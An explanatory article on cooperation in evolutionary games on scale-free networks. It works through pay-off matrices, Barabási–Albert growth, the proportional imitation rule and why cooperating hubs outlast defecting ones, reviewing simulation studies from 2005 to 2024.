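# Cooperation on scale-free networks under pay-off biased imitation, and the effect of average degree

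## The games, the networks and the imitation rule

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population in which successful individuals leave more offspring or are imitated more often. Cooperation is hard to explain in this framework because an individual that gives something up to help others tends to get a lower pay-off than one that only takes help. Cooperation should therefore die out, yet cells, animals and people routinely cooperate. Part of the explanation may be who interacts with whom. Most individuals interact with a small number of others, but a few have far more contacts. In papers published in 2005 and 2006, Francisco Santos, then at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, Jorge Pacheco, a physicist at the University of Lisbon, and colleagues reported that this inequality greatly favoured cooperation in computer simulations.

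The model consists of a two-player game, a network whose links determine who plays with whom, and a rule by which individuals copy neighbours with higher pay-offs. Small differences in any of these can change the outcome.

### The games

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Two cooperators each earn R (the reward), and two defectors each earn P (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's pay-off).

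The prisoner's dilemma is the game in which T > R > P > S. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story behind the name in 1950, and Szabó and Fáth (2007) retell it in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Police hold two burglars in separate cells. If one confesses and the other keeps quiet, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves three years. If both keep quiet, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve two. Keeping quiet counts as cooperating with the other burglar. Whatever the other does, a burglar serves one year less by confessing, so both confess and serve two years each, although they would have served only one if both had kept quiet.

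The unit and zero point of the pay-offs are arbitrary for a single pair of players. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, therefore set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied only T, between 0 and 2, and S, between −1 and 1. On this scale the burglars' game has T = 2 and S = −1, the values in the range least favourable to cooperation.

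Each combination of T and S is a point on a plane, which the lines T = 1 and S = 0 divide into four quadrants. To the right of T = 1, defecting is the better reply to a cooperator. Below S = 0, it is the better reply to a defector. Both are true in the lower right quadrant, the prisoner's dilemma, so a player there does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, occupies the lower left square (T below 1, S below 0). Hunters can bring down a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Szabó and Fáth give two hunters 3 each if they hunt the deer together and 1 each if both go after hares. If only one deserts, the deserter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, these payoffs give T = 0.5 and S = −0.5. A hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who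 stays, but staying is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to stay too.

The upper right square (T above 1, S between 0 and 1) holds the snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than spend the night there, so the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does. If the cost of shovelling rises above the benefit of getting home but stays below twice that benefit, S falls below zero and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The upper left square holds what is usually called the harmony game, which has no dilemma because cooperating is always the better reply.

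Many simulations use the weak prisoner's dilemma, a version of the game with a single parameter, b. Its pay-offs are T = b, with b between 1 and 2, R = 1, and P = S = 0. Martin Nowak and Robert May used nearly the same pay-offs in the 1992 study that started research on cooperation in structured populations. The temptation to exploit a cooperator remains in this version, but a cooperator loses nothing by being exploited, because it would also have earned zero by defecting against a defector. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) that games of this kind sit at the edge of the prisoner's dilemma square, next to the snowdrift game. A result for the weak version may not hold for games deeper inside the square, where S is well below zero.

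### When everyone meets everyone

The standard of comparison is a well-mixed population, in which everyone interacts with everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. In a large population a cooperator then earns, on average over its partners, x + (1 − x)S, and a defector earns xT. The cooperators' advantage is the difference,

x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S.

The replicator equation is the usual model of what follows. In it, x changes at the rate x(1 − x) times this advantage, so cooperators spread when they earn more than defectors and decline when they earn less. The change is faster when the gap in earnings is larger and when the population is more evenly split between the two strategies.

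In the prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so both terms are negative whatever the value of x. Defection takes over from any starting point that includes some defectors. In the weak version, the second term vanishes and the advantage is −x(b − 1). Defectors gain less as cooperators become rare, so the decline in cooperation slows, but defection still takes over.

The stag hunt is different because the two terms have opposite signs. The first, x(1 − T), is positive and grows with the number of cooperators, while the second, (1 − x)S, is negative and shrinks. They cancel when x(1 − S − T) = −S, that is, at

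x* = −S/(1 − S − T).

When the share of cooperators is above x*, they earn more than defectors and their share rises to 1. Below x* they earn less, and it falls to 0. When T = 0.5 and S = −0.8, x* is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62. If half the population cooperates at the start, a cooperator earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 against a defector's 0.25, and cooperation dies out. If 70 per cent cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.7 − 0.24 = 0.46 against a defector's 0.35, and cooperation spreads to everyone. For Rousseau's hunters, with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, the threshold is one half.

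Santos and colleagues started all their simulations with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. From that start, cooperation wins in a well-mixed stag hunt if x* is below one half, which means that −S must be smaller than 1 − T. A cooperator must therefore lose less when its partner defects than it gains by cooperating rather than defecting when its partner cooperates. The boundary of this condition is a diagonal that cuts the stag hunt square of the plane in two.

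In the snowdrift game, the same formula gives the point x* at which cooperators and defectors have equal pay-offs, but both signs are flipped. Cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare and less when they are common, so the population settles at x* from any mixed start.

| Game (R = 1, P = 0) | T | S | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | Everyone defects |
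| Stag hunt | between 0 and 1 | below 0 | Everyone cooperates if the starting share exceeds x*; everyone defects if it falls short |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | between 0 and 1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist, with a share x* of cooperators |
| Harmony | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | Everyone cooperates |

### Rings and Barabási–Albert networks

A network consists of individuals and the links between them. An individual's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours, and the average degree, z, is the mean of k over the population. Since each link has two ends, z equals twice the number of links divided by the number of individuals. The degree distribution, d(k), is the share of individuals with degree k. A well-mixed population of N individuals is a network with every possible link, so everyone has degree N − 1.

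In a ring, N individuals are arranged in a circle and each is linked to its z nearest, half on either side, so z must be even. With z = 4, each individual plays with the next two on its left and the next two on its right. Everyone has degree 4, so the degree distribution is a single spike. Neighbours on a ring are often linked to each other. With z = 4, this is true of three of the six pairs among an individual's neighbours. Distances are also long, with 2,500 links between individuals on opposite sides of a ring of 10,000 with z = 4.

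The contrasting network comes from Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*. They noticed that in several large networks the share of members with k links falls off as a power of k. The exponent is roughly −2.1 for links pointing to web pages, −2.3 for film actors who have appeared together, and −3 for citations of scientific papers. A network with such a distribution is scale-free. The random network models of the time could not produce one because their chance of a very high degree falls exponentially, so hubs, meaning individuals with many times the average degree, hardly ever occur.

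Barabási and Albert's method grows a network from a few individuals. Newcomers join one at a time, and each forms m links to m different individuals already in the network. Each newcomer chooses these individuals at random with probability proportional to degree, so the probability of linking to individual i is i's degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Growth stops when the population reaches the required size. Santos and colleagues grew their networks to full size before starting the game and kept them fixed while it ran.

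Szabó and Fáth illustrate the first steps with m = 2 and a starting triangle of nodes A, B and C. Each has degree 2, so the first newcomer, D, is equally likely to pick any of them. Suppose D links to A and B. The degrees are now 3, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 10, so the first link of the next newcomer, E, goes to A with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.2. Suppose E links to A and C. A now has degree 4 out of a total of 14 and attracts the next link with probability 0.29, twice that of D or E, so an early lead in links tends to grow.

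Each new individual adds m links, and each link raises the degree of two individuals by one. The average degree z of a large network is therefore 2m, or 4 when m = 2. A Barabási–Albert network with m = 2 has almost the same number of links as a ring of the same size with z = 4, but the links are distributed differently among individuals.

The rate of growth determines how unequal the shares are. Barabási and Albert showed that an individual who joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links at step t. In a network that has grown to 10,000 individuals with m = 2, someone who joined at step 100 has about 20 links, someone who joined at step 2,500 has 4, and the last to arrive have only the 2 they brought. It follows that individuals with more than k links joined before step m²t/k², so they make up about m²/k² of the population. In this example, 25 per cent have more than 4 links and 1 per cent have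 more than 20. The degree distribution is d(k) = 2m²/k³, and the exponent of 3 does not depend on m.

A lasting power law requires both growth and a preference for high degrees. When Barabási and Albert let the network grow but had newcomers choose with equal probability, the degree distribution became exponential and the hubs disappeared. When they kept the preference but fixed the number of individuals from the start, a power law appeared for a while, but links kept accumulating until everyone was connected to everyone else. The preference was an older idea, which *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) traces to growth processes associated with Simon and Yule and to a network model that Price published in 1976.

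A Barabási–Albert network differs from a ring in more than its degrees. In a large Barabási–Albert network, two neighbours of the same individual are rarely linked to each other, and distances are short. The oldest individuals, who have the highest degrees, also tend to be linked to each other, more than they would be if the links were shuffled at random while keeping every degree the same. A difference in cooperation between the two networks therefore does not by itself prove that unequal degrees are the cause.

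### The imitation rule

In each generation every pair of neighbours plays the game once. An individual uses the same strategy against all its neighbours, and its total pay-off is the sum of what it earns from them, so someone with 20 neighbours collects from 20 games and someone with 4 neighbours from 4. (Comparing pay-offs per contact instead leads to very different results.) Then comes the copying. Let x and y now stand for individuals, with total pay-offs Px and Py and degrees kx and ky. Individual x picks one of its neighbours, y, at random. If y earned no more than x did, x keeps its strategy. If y earned more, x adopts y's strategy with probability

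(Py − Px)/[max(kx, ky)(T − S)].

Everyone goes through this at the same moment, and the next generation begins.

The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, an individual of degree k earns between kS and kT, so the total pay-offs of two individuals differ by at most T − S times the larger of their degrees.

In an example from the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, individual x is a defector of degree 4 that earned 1.5, so exactly one of its neighbours cooperates. That neighbour, y, has degree 20 and earned 12 because 12 of its own neighbours cooperate. If x picks y, the pay-off gap is 12 − 1.5 = 10.5 and the denominator is 20 × 1.5 = 30, so x becomes a cooperator with probability 0.35. The chance of picking y is one in four, and x's other neighbours are also defectors, so the chance that x changes in this generation is a little under 9 per cent. If y picks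 x, y keeps its strategy because x earned less.

The factor T − S is right only for the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt the highest pay-off is R = 1, which is larger than T, and the formula can go wrong. Suppose that T = 0.5 and S = −0.2, and that a cooperator has 19 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour. The cooperator earns 18.8. The defector, if it has no other cooperating neighbour, earns 0.5. Dividing the gap of 18.3 by 20 × 0.7 gives 1.31, which cannot be a probability. To cover all the games, Santos and colleagues used the denominator

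max(kx, ky)[max(T, 1) − min(S, 0)]

in their 2006 paper. It comes to 20 × 1.2 = 24 in this example, and the probability to 0.76. For the prisoner's dilemma the bracket reduces to T − S again.

Szabó and Fáth call this kind of copying proportional imitation and credit it to Karl Schlag and Dirk Helbing, while Roca and colleagues call it the replicator rule. The second name fits because the rule produces the replicator equation in a well-mixed population, where everyone has the same degree and only players using the lower-earning strategy switch. If defectors earn less, the number who switch is proportional to the product of the share of defectors, the chance that a defector picks a cooperator, and the gap in pay-offs, as in the replicator equation. So when the same rule gives a different result on a network, the difference is due to the network.

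Under this rule, players also never copy a neighbour who earned less and never try a strategy that no neighbour is using. Once everyone in the population uses the same strategy, it therefore stays that way.

Setting P = 0 can change the outcome on a network where degrees differ, although it looked harmless for a single pair of players. Santos and colleagues describe the rule as unaffected by adding a constant to all four pay-offs. This is true on a ring, where everyone has the same degree, but where degrees differ, the constant enters an individual's total once for every neighbour and so changes the totals of hubs most. Suppose we subtract 0.25 from every pay-off in the worked step, as if each meeting carried a small penalty. The defector's total drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the cooperator's from 12 to 7, and the probability of copying falls from 0.35 to 0.22, although the pay-offs in each game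 still differ by the same amounts. In *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a chapter of their textbook on simulating such models, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) made the same subtraction in a prisoner's dilemma on a Barabási–Albert network and found markedly less cooperation.

The formula does not favour cooperators, so a hub with many cooperating neighbours can attract imitators whichever strategy it plays. If a defector replaces the cooperator with 20 neighbours, 12 of them cooperating, it earns 18. A cooperator of degree 4 that earned 3 and picks this defector will copy it with probability 15/30 = 0.5.

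## Rings against scale-free networks in the 2005 simulations

Two papers from 2005 compared cooperation on rings and on Barabási–Albert networks. Santos and Pacheco published *Scale-Free Networks Provide a Unifying Framework for the Emergence of Cooperation* in Physical Review Letters. *Graph topology plays a determinant role in the evolution of cooperation*, by Santos, Rodrigues and Pacheco, followed in Proceedings of the Royal Society B, online that year and in print in 2006. Both papers use the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which the temptation b is the only pay-off that varies, along with total pay-offs and the imitation rule with the larger degree in its denominator.

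### The design

Each simulation had 10,000 individuals, half of them cooperators chosen at random, so a hub was as likely to start as a defector as anyone else. After 10,000 generations of play and imitation, the share of cooperators was averaged over the next 1,000. The result for each value of b is the average of 100 such simulations. The network was fixed, so a cooperator could not drop a defecting neighbour or look for a better one.

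The simulations need the long run-in because defectors tend to gain ground in the first generations on any network. When half the population cooperates, an individual of degree k has k/2 cooperating neighbours on average, and earns k/2 if it cooperates and bk/2 if it defects. The outcome depends on whether cooperators later recover.

Because the results are averaged over runs, a figure of 80 per cent could mean that four fifths of the population cooperated in every run, or that everyone cooperated in 80 runs and nobody did in the other 20.

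The simulations stopped at b = 2 because above that value, cooperating every time is no longer the best a pair can do. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would each earn b/2 per game on average, which is more than the 1 they each get from mutual cooperation once b exceeds 2.

### The results with four neighbours on average

Cooperators do only a little better on rings with z = 4 than in a well-mixed population. They survive when b is barely above 1 but disappear while the temptation is still small. On Barabási–Albert networks with the same average degree, cooperators make up more than 80 per cent of the population over most of the range of b, and less only when b is large.

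A ring protects cooperators only weakly. Where a long row of cooperators meets a long row of defectors, the cooperator at the border has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, and the one behind it has three and earns 3. The defector at the border is a neighbour of both and earns 2b. At b = 1.2 this is 2.4, so the defector may still copy the second cooperator, but from b = 1.5 upwards neither cooperator earns more than the defector. Long rows are also rare at the start. When half the population cooperates at random, the average row of cooperators is two long. In a lone pair among defectors, each cooperator earns 1, while the defectors immediately on either side earn 2b.

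Li, Wu and colleagues (2009) independently reproduced the scale-free result in *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks*. They used the same game, rule and population size as the 2005 simulations, and ran ten simulations on each of ten networks for every value of b. They discarded 50,000 generations instead of the 10,000 discarded in 2005, which showed that the high cooperation persists in longer runs. With z = 4, everyone on the Barabási–Albert networks cooperated up to b = 1.4, and cooperation continued to dominate up to b = 2. They also extended the range to b = 3 and reported no change.

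The 2005 simulations also covered populations from 128 individuals to a million. Cooperation dominated on the scale-free networks throughout, with larger fluctuations in the small populations. Hub size is probably part of the reason. By Barabási and Albert's growth formula, the oldest individual in a network of N has about m√N links, which for m = 2 is roughly 23 in a population of 128, 200 in one of 10,000 and 2,000 in one of a million. A hub with 23 links reaches almost a fifth of a population of 128, so early chance events at one hub can decide the outcome of a run, whereas the largest hub among 10,000 reaches only 2 per cent. Santos and colleagues found the same pattern in 2006 for populations of 100 to 100,000, but near the lower end, the outcomes were not clear-cut because of chance differences in how the network grew and who copied whom.

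### What "the entire range" covers

Santos and Pacheco concluded that cooperation becomes the "dominating trait throughout the entire range of parameters". For the prisoner's dilemma, they varied b from 1 to 2 with S fixed at zero, which covers only the upper edge of the prisoner's dilemma square. They also tried a slightly negative S and found no change. Their other game was the snowdrift game, in which S is above zero. Their claim is correct for the games they simulated, but it does not cover dilemmas in which a cooperator loses a substantial amount to every defector it meets.

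In *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm moved inside the square, to a baseline of T = 1.1875 and S = −0.1875. Both values are multiples of one sixteenth, which a computer can store without rounding. Otherwise they kept close to the original design, with 10,000 individuals, half of them initially cooperators, total pay-offs, the same imitation rule and a Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of about 4. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent within a few thousand generations.

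Cooperation vanished on a ring with z = 4 and on rings rewired by moving each link to a random place with a probability of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Rewiring makes distances on a ring much shorter and breaks up its tight neighbourhoods, but it leaves most degrees close to the average and creates no large hubs. Short distances alone therefore cannot account for the cooperation on the Barabási–Albert network.

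In a harsher dilemma, with T = 1.375 and S = −0.375, the whole population on the Barabási–Albert network defected within a few hundred generations. Izquierdo and colleagues show one representative run for each setting instead of averages over many, but they describe this outcome as consistent.

Cooperation survives on these networks in one game when the temptation is as high as 2, but dies out completely in the other when it is only 1.375, because the games differ in S, the payoff to a cooperator whose opponent defects.

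### Why losses to defectors matter more than the temptation

In both of the 2024 games T and S add up to 1, so cooperating lowers a player's pay-off by the same amount whatever its partner does. That amount is 0.1875 in the baseline and 0.375 in the harsher game. Each game is equivalent to one in which a cooperator gives up this amount to give its partner a benefit, which is about 6.3 times as large in the baseline and about 3.7 times as large in the harsher game. Because the harsher game raises T and lowers S equally, these two runs alone cannot show which change destroyed cooperation, but a comparison with the weak dilemma can. Everyone in the simulations of Li and colleagues cooperated when the temptation b was 1.4 and S was zero, whereas nobody did with nearly the same temptation and S at −0.375.

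Santos and colleagues had already seen this asymmetry when they simulated the whole plane in 2006. On Barabási–Albert networks, a higher T did not threaten cooperation as long as S was not negative. In the prisoner's dilemma square, cooperators survived only when S was above a certain value, and Santos and colleagues judged that the loss to a defector deterred cooperation more than the temptation did. Antonioni and Tomassini (2012), in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, simulated the same plane in steps of 0.05, with 4,000 individuals, a higher average degree and a new network for each of 100 runs per point. Their results were very similar, and letting individuals update one at a time instead of all at once made little difference.

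The pay-offs of a hub help to explain why S matters so much. A cooperator with k neighbours, n of whom cooperate, earns n + (k − n)S. When S is zero, defecting neighbours neither add to the hub's pay-off nor reduce it. When S is negative, each of them reduces it, and a hub can have a great many. The table compares four games, using the example of a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours, only 25 of whom cooperate. The column before the hub's pay-off shows how much less an average cooperator earns per game than an average defector in a well-mixed population split evenly between the two.

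| Game | T | S | Cooperators' shortfall at an even split | Total pay-off of the cooperating hub | Outcome on Barabási–Albert networks, z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak dilemma, b = 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 25 | Everyone cooperates |
| Weak dilemma, b = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 25 | Cooperation persists |
| 2024 baseline | 1.1875 | −0.1875 | 0.1875 | 10.9 | Nearly everyone cooperates |
| 2024 harsher game | 1.375 | −0.375 | 0.375 | −3.1 | Everyone defects |

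The hub's pay-off fits the outcomes better than the well-mixed measure does. By the well-mixed measure, the weak dilemma with b = 2 is the hardest of the four for cooperators when half the population cooperates, and it gets harder as cooperation spreads, whereas the harsher 2024 game does not. Yet cooperation survives in the weak dilemma and disappears in the 2024 game. A hub that earns 25 is an attractive model for most of its neighbours, including any defector whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub and which therefore earns just T. A hub that earns −3.1 does worse than even a defector with no cooperating neighbours, so no defector will copy it, and it may copy any defector it picks.

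In the weak dilemma, this hub needs only two cooperating neighbours to out-earn a defector whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub, for any b below 2 and however many of the other 98 defect. It needs 17 in the 2024 baseline and 29 in the harsher game. About 50 of its neighbours cooperate at the random start, so it begins above all these thresholds, but defectors tend to become more common in the early generations. The hub can lose fewer cooperating neighbours in the harsher game than in the weak dilemma before it drops below the threshold, and each neighbour that switches to defection lowers its pay-off by 1.375 instead of 1.

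If this explanation is right, limiting the number of games a hub plays should sometimes help cooperation when S is negative, but not when S is zero. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno (2011), in *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities*, limited the number of partners on Barabási–Albert networks of 4,000 individuals with z = 4. In each round, every individual randomly chose neighbours to play with, up to a fixed limit. This took few games away from hubs, because neighbours with fewer links than the limit still played with everyone they were linked to, including hubs. By their formula, a hub with 100 neighbours still played about 96 games under a limit of 20. Only games between two individuals who both had more neighbours than the limit could be lost, so the experiment tests the explanation only weakly. It also used a different copying rule, under which individuals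 occasionally imitate a neighbour who earned less, so every run ends with either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The study measured how often cooperation won.

In the weak dilemma, raising the limit on partners made cooperation win more often, until the effect levelled off well below the degree of the largest hub. When cooperating had a cost in every game, a moderate limit produced more cooperation than no limit at benefits between 4 and 4.9 times the cost, which lie between the two 2024 games. Consistent with the arithmetic above, Poncela and colleagues explain that more games mean more losses to defecting neighbours only when cooperating has a cost. Very tight limits, of about ten partners or fewer, always reduced cooperation. Under an imitation rule like that of 2005, a moderate limit still worked best, but its advantage was smaller.

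Cooperation collapses in a similar way when contacts are made costly by another method. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki, 2024) kept the weak dilemma but subtracted a fixed cost per link from both players' pay-offs. Individuals copied the neighbour with the highest pay-off, apart from one error in a thousand updates, and the average degree in the runs followed over time was 12, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those of 2005. At b = 1.5, almost everyone on a Barabási–Albert network cooperated when a link cost 0.40. At 0.48 cooperators and defectors coexisted, and at 0.46 the population alternated between near-universal cooperation and coexistence. Cooperation broke down less abruptly on random networks, where degrees vary much less, and at high link costs it was more common there than on the scale-free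 networks.

Miękisz and colleagues estimated the critical cost by considering a single defector among cooperators in a population of 10,000 with an average degree of 8. The defector has 8 neighbours on average and earns 8(1.5 − γ), where γ is the cost of a link. Its neighbours have about 18.4 links on average, because individuals with many links are neighbours of many others. Such a neighbour earns 1 from everyone it is linked to except the defector and bears the cost of all its links, so its pay-off is 17.4 − 18.4γ. If links are free, the cooperator earns 17.4 and the defector 12. But the cooperator has more than twice as many links, so its advantage shrinks as γ rises and disappears at about 0.52, slightly above the cost at which cooperation broke down in the simulations.

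## Why cooperating hubs last and defecting hubs do not

In the estimate by Miękisz and colleagues, the cooperator out-earned the defector only because it had more than twice as many links. A defector can have many links too, and at a random start about half the hubs defect. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues explain why hubs nevertheless end up cooperating with an argument that has four steps:

1. An individual with more neighbours plays more games, so it can earn more.
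2. Individuals copy neighbours who earn more, so a hub with a high income passes its strategy on to its neighbours.
3. A defecting hub loses income when its neighbours copy it, because it was living off their cooperation. A cooperating hub gains income when its neighbours copy it.
4. A defecting hub that has become poor copies a cooperating hub that has stayed rich.

Defecting hubs attract imitators too, so the difference has to come from what copying does to the hub's own income.

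### Equal and unequal numbers of neighbours

Santos and colleagues illustrated the effect of degree in 2006 with a cooperator that has N1 neighbours and a defector that has N2. Each has ND neighbours who defect, and all their other neighbours cooperate. Their total pay-offs are

PC = (N1 − ND) + S·ND = N1 + (S − 1)ND

PD = (N2 − ND)T.

If both have the same number of neighbours, N, the defector is ahead by

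PD − PC = (N − ND)(T − 1) − S·ND.

The term (N − ND)(T − 1) is the extra income a defector gets from cooperating neighbours, and −S·ND is what a cooperator loses to defecting neighbours. As in a well-mixed population, neither term can be negative in the prisoner's dilemma, so the defector earns more, except in the weak prisoner's dilemma when all their neighbours defect and both earn zero. On a ring, a cooperator can therefore earn more than a defector only if it has fewer defecting neighbours.

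When degrees are unequal, a cooperator can earn more than a defector. In the weak dilemma with b = 1.5, if a cooperator and a defector each have four neighbours, two of them defectors, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 3. If the cooperator has 20 neighbours instead, still with only two defectors among them, it earns 18 and the defector still earns 3. But if the defector has 20 neighbours, two of them defectors, and the cooperator has four, the defector earns 27 and the cooperator 2.

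Assuming that both have the same number of defecting neighbours favours the hub, which would normally have more of them. A fairer comparison gives both the same share, p, of cooperating neighbours. In the weak dilemma the cooperator then earns pN1 and the defector bpN2, so the cooperator earns more when N1 is more than b times N2. Twice as many neighbours are enough for any b below 2, whatever the value of p. A negative S makes the requirement stricter. In the harsher of the two 2024 games (T = 1.375, S = −0.375), the cooperator needs more than 2.2 times as many neighbours as the defector when half of each player's neighbours cooperate. When only a quarter cooperate, the cooperator's total is negative, so no number of neighbours is enough.

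All this depends on total pay-offs: if individuals compared pay-offs per contact, a hub would have no such advantage.

### What copying does to a hub's income

Individuals with few neighbours are much more likely to consider copying a hub than the hub is to consider copying them. Someone with two neighbours, one of them a hub, picks the hub as a possible model in half of all generations, while a hub with 50 neighbours picks any given neighbour in only 2 per cent. Strategies therefore spread mainly from hubs to their neighbours, and the neighbours' new strategies then change what the hub earns.

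Each defecting neighbour that switches to cooperation raises a cooperating hub's income by 1 − S, or 1 in the weak dilemma. Each cooperating neighbour that switches to defection lowers a defecting hub's income by T. A defector therefore loses income as its neighbours copy it, while a cooperator gains income and becomes harder to displace. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe this as negative feedback for defectors. They also found that a cooperating hub can out-earn a defector with few links more easily than it can out-earn a defecting hub, so it tends to convert its own neighbours first. The income they bring then helps it to out-earn the defecting hub.

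### Two linked hubs

Suppose hub A cooperates, hub B defects, and the two are linked. Each also has 49 leaves, individuals whose only neighbour is that hub, and all the leaves start as cooperators. Each hub therefore has 50 neighbours, so with b = 1.5 the denominator in the imitation rule is 50 × 1.5 = 75 whenever either individual being compared is a hub.

In the first generation, A earns 49 from its leaves and nothing from B. B earns 1.5 from each of its 50 neighbours, for a total of 75, the most that anyone with 50 neighbours can earn. B's leaves earn nothing. Each of them can only pick B, and copies it with probability 75/75 = 1, so all 49 defect in the next generation.

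This is also the only moment when A risks changing strategy. It picks B with probability 1/50 and would then copy it with probability 26/75, so the overall risk is about 0.7 per cent.

From the second generation on, B's only cooperating neighbour is A, and B's income has dropped from 75 to 1.5. A still earns 49, more than any of its neighbours, so it has nobody to copy. B picks A once in 50 generations on average and then copies it with probability 47.5/75, or 0.63. B therefore has about a 1.3 per cent chance of switching to cooperation in each generation, and the average wait is 79 generations. This is much longer than the single generation in which B's leaves switched to defection, but short compared with the 10,000-generation run-in of the 2005 simulations.

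This step is fast only because A earns so much. If A earned only 2, it would still earn more than B, but B would copy it only once in 7,500 generations on average.

The defecting hub has its greatest possible advantage when all the leaves start as cooperators. The result is the same from a start closer to that of the simulations, with 24 of each hub's 49 leaves cooperating. A then earns 24 and B earns 37.5. Each of B's cooperating leaves copies B with probability 0.5, while each of A's defecting leaves copies A with probability 0.3. After one generation, A has on average 31.5 cooperating leaves and B has 12, so A has overtaken B, earning 31.5 against 19.5.

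Szabó and Fáth simulated a cooperating hub linked to a defecting hub, with b = 1.5, 49 other neighbours for each hub and half of those neighbours cooperating at the start. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperation rose around the cooperating hub and fell around the defecting one, until the cooperating hub had the higher income. The outcome was the same when the number of neighbours differed slightly. However, it requires that both hubs have many neighbours and that the rest of the population does not influence those neighbours too strongly. Szabó and Fáth represented that influence by letting the neighbours copy one another at random with a probability of 0.1.

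### Where the example stalls

Without such random copying, the example does not end in full cooperation. Once B switches to cooperation, it earns 1 from A and nothing from its 49 defecting leaves. Each leaf earns 1.5 by exploiting B. The leaves now earn more than B, so they do not copy it.

B may also switch back to defecting. It picks one of its leaves in 49 generations out of 50 and copies it with probability 0.5/75, so its chance of switching back is about 0.65 per cent per generation. When it defects, it earns 1.5 again and may copy A again. B therefore alternates between the two strategies, cooperating about two thirds of the time, while its leaves defect forever.

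The stall ends if B is linked to another cooperating hub. B then has 51 neighbours and earns 2 as a cooperator, more than its leaves do, so it has no reason to switch back.

| Situation | Hub B | B's income | Income of each of B's leaves | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Defects | 75 | 0 (cooperating) | All the leaves copy B |
| After the leaves have copied B | Defects | 1.5 | 0 (defecting) | B copies A with a chance of 1.3 per cent per generation |
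| After B has copied A | Cooperates | 1 | 1.5 (defecting) | The leaves do not follow, and B may switch back |
| With another cooperating hub as a neighbour | Cooperates | 2 | 1.5 (defecting) | The leaves begin to follow |

At first, each leaf copies B with a probability of only 0.5/76.5, or about 0.65 per cent, per generation. But with 49 leaves, the first switches after fewer than four generations on average, and each leaf that switches adds 1 to B's income. When ten have switched, B earns 12 and each remaining leaf copies it with a probability of about 14 per cent. If the number of leaves switching in each generation equalled its expected value, about 35 leaves would cooperate after ten generations and nearly all of them after 13.

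Like a second hub, a neighbour shared between hubs can start the spread of cooperation that single-link leaves block. In a Barabási–Albert network with z = 4, every node has at least two neighbours, so there are no true leaves. After B has switched, a defector linked to both A and B earns 3 by exploiting them, but it picks A half the time and copies it with a probability of about 0.6. The defector therefore has roughly a 30 per cent chance of switching in each generation, and when it does, B's income rises to 2.

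*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence for two hubs, each with its own leaves. One hub starts to cooperate, a stable group of cooperators forms around it, the other hub switches, and cooperation spreads to the remaining leaves. But in this model cooperation often fails partway. Individuals compare average pay-offs, and these only slightly affect whom they copy, so a cooperating hub can easily copy one of its many defecting neighbours before the group around it is complete.

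Meng and colleagues then made individuals reconsider their strategies at a rate inversely proportional to their degree. A hub that had begun to cooperate now did so for longer, which gave its neighbours time to copy it. Of the four kinds of network they compared, scale-free networks had needed the highest ratio of benefit to cost for cooperation to have an advantage, but with this change they needed the lowest. The 2005 imitation rule also protects a cooperating hub, because nobody copies a neighbour who earned less. Once A earns 49, it will not copy a defecting leaf, however many there are.

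### Who occupies the hubs

If the argument is right, defectors should survive mainly among individuals with few links. In 2005 Santos and his co-authors checked this by counting defectors at each degree in populations of 1,000 individuals, with z = 4 and b = 1.7. Cooperation was most common among individuals with the highest degrees, as Szabó and Fáth note in their review. Santos and colleagues also report that cooperators came to occupy the hubs in their 2006 simulations, although the random start gave them no advantage there. But a count at the end of a run is not enough to tell whether hubs stay cooperative or keep switching.

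Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, tracked individuals' strategies over time, using the weak dilemma and the 2005 imitation rule on networks of 4,000 individuals with z = 4. They waited at least 5,000 generations for the share of cooperators to settle, then recorded everyone's strategy for another 10,000. Some individuals cooperated throughout, some defected throughout, and the rest switched back and forth. Over a wide range of b, those who switched were the largest group, even though the overall share of cooperators was steady.

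On scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected core that contained the hubs, while the permanent defectors formed several separate clusters. As b rose, the core lost its outer members first, and the hubs remained cooperators until the core vanished. On random networks, the permanent cooperators often split into several clusters.

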